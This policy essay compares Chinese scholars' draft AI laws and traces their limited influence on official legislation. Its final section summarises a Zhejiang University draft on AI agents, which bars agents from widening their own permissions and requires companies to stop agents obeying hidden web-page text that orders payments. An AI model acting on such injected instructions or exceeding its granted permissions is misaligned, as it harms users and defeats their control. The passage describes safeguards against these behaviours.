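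Article 72 of the Scholars' Draft AI Law allows medical staff to use AI decisions only as a reference, so a doctor must make the final choice. This safeguard is useful if the doctor has the time and confidence to reject the model's output. The article does not specify who is liable when both the doctor and the model are wrong. Cheng argued at the roundtable that a separate health-sector law should settle liability for medical AI, which may explain the omission.

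If the model recommended a fatal dose because of a flaw in its training, patients at other hospitals using it would be in danger too. Unlike the Model AI Law, the Scholars' Draft AI Law lets the company decide whether to interrupt the system. This is a serious weakness, because a company that earns money from the model has a reason to keep it running.

The patient's family could sue under either draft. Article 85 of the Scholars' Draft AI Law makes a provider of critical AI liable unless it proves it was not at fault. The Model AI Law applies a similar rule to developers as well as providers, and to all kinds of AI. The Scholars' Draft AI Law adds a claim for punitive damages in serious cases where the company knew of a significant risk and did nothing (Article 89).

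### Is one draft precautionary and the other flexible?

Wang and colleagues call the Model AI Law centralised and precautionary, and the Scholars' Draft AI Law flexible and tiered. "Centralised" is fair, since the Model AI Law puts one new office in charge, while the Scholars' Draft relies on existing departments. "Precautionary" is right for AI on the negative list but fits unlisted AI poorly, because both drafts require companies to check unlisted products before release but not to get approval.

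The paper also makes the Scholars' Draft AI Law look more lenient than it is. It says companies must comply only after officials designate their AI as critical. That is true of registration, but Article 51 requires security measures from the planning stage, a point Yang also made at the roundtable. A developer that waited for official notice might already have broken the law. The paper describes developers of critical AI as presumed to be at fault, whereas Article 85 applies that presumption to providers. It also uses "general AI" for non-critical AI, which is confusing because the draft uses the term for broadly capable systems.

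Several of the paper's authors helped draft version 3.0 of the Model AI Law, but this doesn't seem to have biased the comparison in that law's favour, since they credit the other draft with more flexibility and a clearer commitment to innovation. The paper discusses only versions up to 2.0.

Zhou Hui considers the negative list friendlier to business. He said at the roundtable that his team avoided grading AI by risk because unclear standards could upset companies' plans and raise their compliance costs. That concern is valid for Article 50, which doesn't set the size at which a foundation model becomes critical. A published list would be clearer, as long as its entries were specific and the Office didn't change them too often.

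## Whether the drafts have shaped official policy

A scholars' draft can influence a law in three ways. It can help persuade officials to write the law at all. It can supply concepts, such as a permit system or a new regulator, which officials put into their own words. It can also supply wording that appears in the official bill. Influence on wording is the easiest to prove, because anyone can compare the two documents. Influence on concepts is much harder to prove, because officials and scholars can arrive at the same idea independently or take it from the same source.

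The Model AI Law and the Scholars' Draft AI Law have influenced policy only if officials have read them, official texts contain the same ideas, and those ideas would be missing if nobody had written the drafts. Without evidence for the third condition, a resemblance shows only that scholars and officials agree.

### The privacy law as a precedent

Scholars who worked on a draft of the Personal Information Protection Law started from a stronger position than those drafting AI laws. A government office had asked for their draft, so at least some officials presumably read it. The team, which included Zhou Hanhua, finished in 2005, but the official effort then stalled for years. By the time officials resumed work in the late 2010s, technology and the surrounding law had changed so much that the draft was no longer usable. In the introduction to the DigiChina forum, Graham Webster writes that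 little of the draft's content is visible in the law that took effect in 2021.

Zhou Hanhua also wanted a new agency for personal data, as Mingli Shi recalled in the same forum, but the CAC received the coordinating role. The CASS team's proposed National AI Office could easily be passed over for an existing agency too.

This is only one case, and comparing texts can't detect every kind of influence. The 2005 draft may have kept people interested in the subject, or people who later advised on the law may have learned from it. But the case suggests that a draft becomes less useful while officials wait, and AI has changed faster since 2023 than data processing did after 2005. The CASS team, however, has kept revising its text.

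### The law's place on the agenda

The State Council released its 2023 legislative plan on 6 June 2023. The plan's annex, 国务院 (2023), lists 17 bills that the government meant to submit to the NPC Standing Committee, each with the department responsible for drafting it. The AI law is in a longer list of bills still in preparation, with no department named. Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023) linked the law's inclusion to the rapid development of ChatGPT and similar tools.

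The AI law went on the agenda in June 2023. Zhou Hui's team published version 1.0 of the Model AI Law two months later, and Zhang's group published its draft in March 2024, so neither draft can have influenced that decision. Some of the drafters may have argued for a law before June 2023.

The drafts might still have helped to keep the law on the agenda, though the later plans give little sign of it. The 2024 plan again listed the AI law among the bills in preparation (Geopolitechs, 2024). Akin wrote that the government would submit the bill that year, which was too optimistic. Bills can stay in preparation for a long time. The telecommunications law and the consumption tax law were on that list in 2023 and were still there in 2025. But the annex to the 2025 plan lists 16 bills for submission and 25 in preparation, none of them an AI law (国务院, 2025). The State Council dropped the bill after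 both teams had published complete texts.

In March 2025, the NPC Standing Committee promised more research on legislation for AI, the digital economy and big data, China Daily reported. Its 2025 plan included AI legislation, according to Legal 500's guide *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. Werner's post for BABL AI specifies that this was a project for "preliminary review". NPC Observer's *Chinese Legislature's Preliminary Agenda for 2025* (2025) calls such entries "backup projects" and explains that most of them won't come up for review that year.

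Requests from deputies don't seem to have sped up the legislation. Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* reports that deputies submitted 268 bills at the 2025 session, and that the committees handling them gave no meaningful update on the proposed AI law.

Official language became firmer during 2026. In March the Standing Committee still promised only to strengthen research, according to China Daily's *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026). On 11 May the State Council's new plan called for faster "comprehensive legislation" on the healthy development of AI. It also called for laws on the shared elements of AI systems, such as data, computing power and algorithms, and on important uses, as Legal Daily reported. The Standing Committee's plan, published the same day, kept AI among the backup projects, and China Daily's *China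 outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) did not include AI among its headline bills.

On 31 July the spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, said the agency would speed up the legislative process for the AI law, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of department at the NDRC, promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" legislation. In Caixin's account, Wang said the government would systematically sum up China's experience of governing AI, and didn't mention any academic text.

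At a conference in Beijing, Justice Ministry official Yang Xiangbin also called for progress on AI legislation, according to Beijing News' *司法部杨向斌：数字时代下应推进人工智能相关立法* (2026). But the Standing Committee session that ended on 6 November passed no AI law. The only AI item Xinhua reported from the final votes was the ratification of an agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

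### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

The closest thing to an official AI law so far is Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, which the Standing Committee added in October 2025. The amendment had its first reading in September and its second on 24 October. The Legislative Affairs Commission received 162 public comments between the readings, according to Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025). An official said in China Daily's *Nation to update cyber law to strengthen AI oversight* (2025) that the amendment would strengthen monitoring and regulation of AI's security risks.

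Legal 500 notes that the article creates no detailed duties for companies. The table sets its contents beside those of the two drafts.

| Subject | Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | Model AI Law | Scholars' Draft AI Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for industry | Basic research, key technologies such as algorithms, infrastructure | Computing infrastructure, databases, tax credits for spending on safety (version 2.0) | Computing power, algorithms, data |
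| Ethics | The state improves ethical norms | A committee of experts on AI ethics (version 2.0) | Ethics review comes first among the basic principles |
| Risk | The state strengthens monitoring and safety regulation | Permits for AI on the negative list | Extra duties for critical AI, and a system of monitoring and warnings |
| Who regulates | "The state" | A National AI Office | Existing departments |

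All three texts combine support for industry with ethics and risk control. Article 20 contains none of the proposals that distinguish the two drafts from each other. It has no negative list, no category of critical AI and no new regulator. It also does not settle who pays when AI causes harm, or whether developers may train models on copyrighted works.

The ideas that appear in both the drafts and official policy are older than the drafts. Han Xuzhi, one of Zhang's co-authors, pointed out at the Beihang roundtable that a Politburo meeting in April 2023 had called for developing general AI, fostering innovation and guarding against risks. That was four months before version 1.0 of the Model AI Law. Zheng Zhifeng, another speaker, observed that both drafts arrange their measures for industry around algorithms, computing power and data. Zheng called this grouping the standard academic view,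 citing a 2020 American report.

Some ideas also passed from officials to scholars. Zhang said at the roundtable that the Scholars' Draft AI Law puts into practice the "people-centred" approach of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which the government had issued in October 2023. If the official bill is also people-centred, that will not be evidence of the draft's influence.

Someone who had never seen either draft could have written Article 20. Even if its writers did know the drafts, the article is not evidence that the ideas would have been missing without them.

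### Two closer resemblances

The State Council's 2026 plan looks more like something the scholars proposed. Zheng had argued in 2024 that an AI law should lay down general rules and deliberately leave gaps. Laws on data, algorithms and computing power would fill some, and laws on particular uses, such as self-driving cars, would fill others. The plan of May 2026 has the same three parts, and so does Wang Ruomeng's statement in November.

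This is probably the best evidence for influence on concepts, but it is weak. A general law with special laws around it is an ordinary way to organise legislation, and Zheng cited the EU's AI Act and data laws as a working example. China also had separate laws on data and personal information before anyone drafted an AI law.

The other resemblance is in the ethics review measures that took effect in March 2026. According to Legal 500, an organisation's own ethics committee reviews most AI work, but some high-risk projects, including highly autonomous AI in safety-critical settings, may also need a review by outside experts. Like the negative list, the measures single out a class of risky AI for outside scrutiny, and they can apply before a product exists. But the ministries could have built on the government's own 2023 trial measures on ethics review in science and technology, which Zhou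 Hui cited at the roundtable as an existing rule.

Some officials have probably read the drafts, though they may have rejected them. Government advisers helped draft version 2.0 of the Model AI Law, and the legislature's staff follow the academic debate. In July 2024, four months after Zhang's group published its draft, Wang Hongyu of the Legislative Affairs Commission's research office gave a keynote speech on AI legislation at a Beijing conference. Wang later developed the speech into an article for an academic journal.

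### Whether to pass a comprehensive law now

The drafts can supply text for a comprehensive AI law only if the government decides to write one, and Chinese scholars disagree about when it should. At the Beihang roundtable, Zhou Hui argued that China's existing AI rules rank too low in the legal order, which limits what they can cover and which regulatory tools they can use. Cheng Ying reported that companies found it hard to tell where large-model evaluation ended and ethics review began, and that the two partly overlapped. A statute could merge the two processes into one system.

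Zhang focused more on international competition. She said countries compete through the quality of their laws as well as their technology, and pointed to the EU's AI Act, the 2023 US executive order and a United Nations resolution. She also wanted the law to relieve companies of some duties and liability. This relief would address the complaint that legislation would slow the industry, but a law that mostly grants exemptions would do less for safety.

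Zhi Zhenfeng favors starting with rules for particular fields because industries use AI very differently. Zhi told Legal Daily that separate rules can be more precise, while a law covering everything risks becoming a set of vague principles. Court cases and local legislation would meanwhile show what works. Zhi argues that a comprehensive law should wait until lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how the current rules perform.

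These conditions are reasonable, but Zhi did not say how to tell when China has met them. AI keeps changing, so an official who wanted to postpone the law could always say that nobody understands the technology well enough. Zhi also wanted to give the rules on algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment a higher legal rank at a suitable time. That is close to Zhou Hui's complaint, so the two disagree more about timing than about whether the present rules are adequate.

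In *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), Yao Xu of Fudan University said an all-encompassing law was "by no means the best path" and cited the EU's difficulties in applying its own act to high-risk AI. Yao preferred to adjust existing rules quickly. For example, Yao thought regulators should consider whether to reform the 2023 generative AI measures' filing procedure, which nearly 800 models had completed.

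Yao's objection applies to a long, detailed statute much more than to a short one. Cheng had recommended general wording, with separate laws for fields such as health care and self-driving cars. But the draft Cheng helped write has more than 90 articles, including rules for medicine, journalism and the courts. If legislators want a short framework law, they will have little use for most of that text.

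Zhang herself now puts more weight on gradual regulation. In *Progressive AI regulation*, Zhang (2026) praised China's sequence of targeted rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and, most recently, AI companions. She wrote that good governance may depend "less on a unified grand design" than on responding to risks as they emerge. The column doesn't mention the Scholars' Draft AI Law.

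She has not given up on a law, since she described the current rules as part of a transition to a "more comprehensive, higher-level AI legal framework". In 2024 she had also proposed completing the regulatory system in steps. She wrote the column for an English-language state newspaper, where an author has good reason to present existing policy favourably. Still, the column gives little sign that she had led the drafting of a complete AI law.

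Wang Hongyu's views matter more for the outcome, because the Legislative Affairs Commission works on bills directly. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) reported that Wang's article set out new priorities while keeping to the earlier thinking. Wang's seniority is unclear, as Geopolitechs called Wang the director of the research office, while MLex called Wang a division chief within it. Either way, an article under an official's own name doesn't commit the legislature.

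In its 2026 plan, the government calls for both comprehensive legislation and separate laws on data, algorithms and particular uses, and ministries continue to issue new rules in the meantime. Each new rule leaves less for a comprehensive law to regulate and gives lawmakers an official model to copy instead of the scholars' drafts.

### New drafts from Zhejiang University

Scholars clearly think there is still time to influence the law. Version 1.0 of Zhejiang University's draft, published in October 2026, deals with disputes that have become common since 2023. Caixin's examples were an illustrator whose work a company uses to train AI without permission, and a person who needs evidence against the makers of a face-swapped video. Version 2.0 followed on 7 November, four days after the NDRC's statement.

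The new version focuses on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. According to 杨 (2026), in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版*, users must be able to set an agent's task, its permissions and how long they last under the draft, and the agent may not widen its own permissions by reinterpreting the task or calling on other tools. Li Wenlong, one of the drafters, gave the example that an agent asked to compare prices at two restaurants may not go on to order a meal.

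Under the Zhejiang draft, actions that could do serious or irreversible harm, such as transferring money or deleting important data, need either human confirmation or limits that the user has set in advance. Companies must also prevent an agent from treating outside content as an instruction, such as hidden text on a web page telling it to make a payment. Ordinary users can stop a task themselves at any time, and the company must pass the order on to the other systems involved. Version 1.0 of the Model AI Law specifically provides for human takeover only for AI on the negative list, and gives that power to the provider's side.

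Under the draft, a user's permission does not entitle an agent to access every platform. But a platform that already opens an interface to its own agent, or to someone else's, must publish its conditions and may not refuse a competitor without good reason. The draft leaves open how to treat agents that have no such interface and work by reading the screen and simulating clicks.

If an agent orders the wrong meal, the draft treats whether the order is valid and who pays for the loss as separate questions. An order within the user's authorisation binds the user, since the agent is not a legal person. Companies that breached their duties share liability according to their fault, their control over the system and their part in causing the damage. The company that deals with the user must accept the complaint even if another firm's model caused the error. Whoever holds the relevant records should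 normally answer a justified request for them within 15 working days.

These rules are more specific about agents than anything in the two older drafts, so a ministry could find them useful without waiting for a comprehensive law. Legal 500 lists AI agents among the subjects on which China introduced or implemented rules in 2026, so here too the drafters' proposals compete with official rules.
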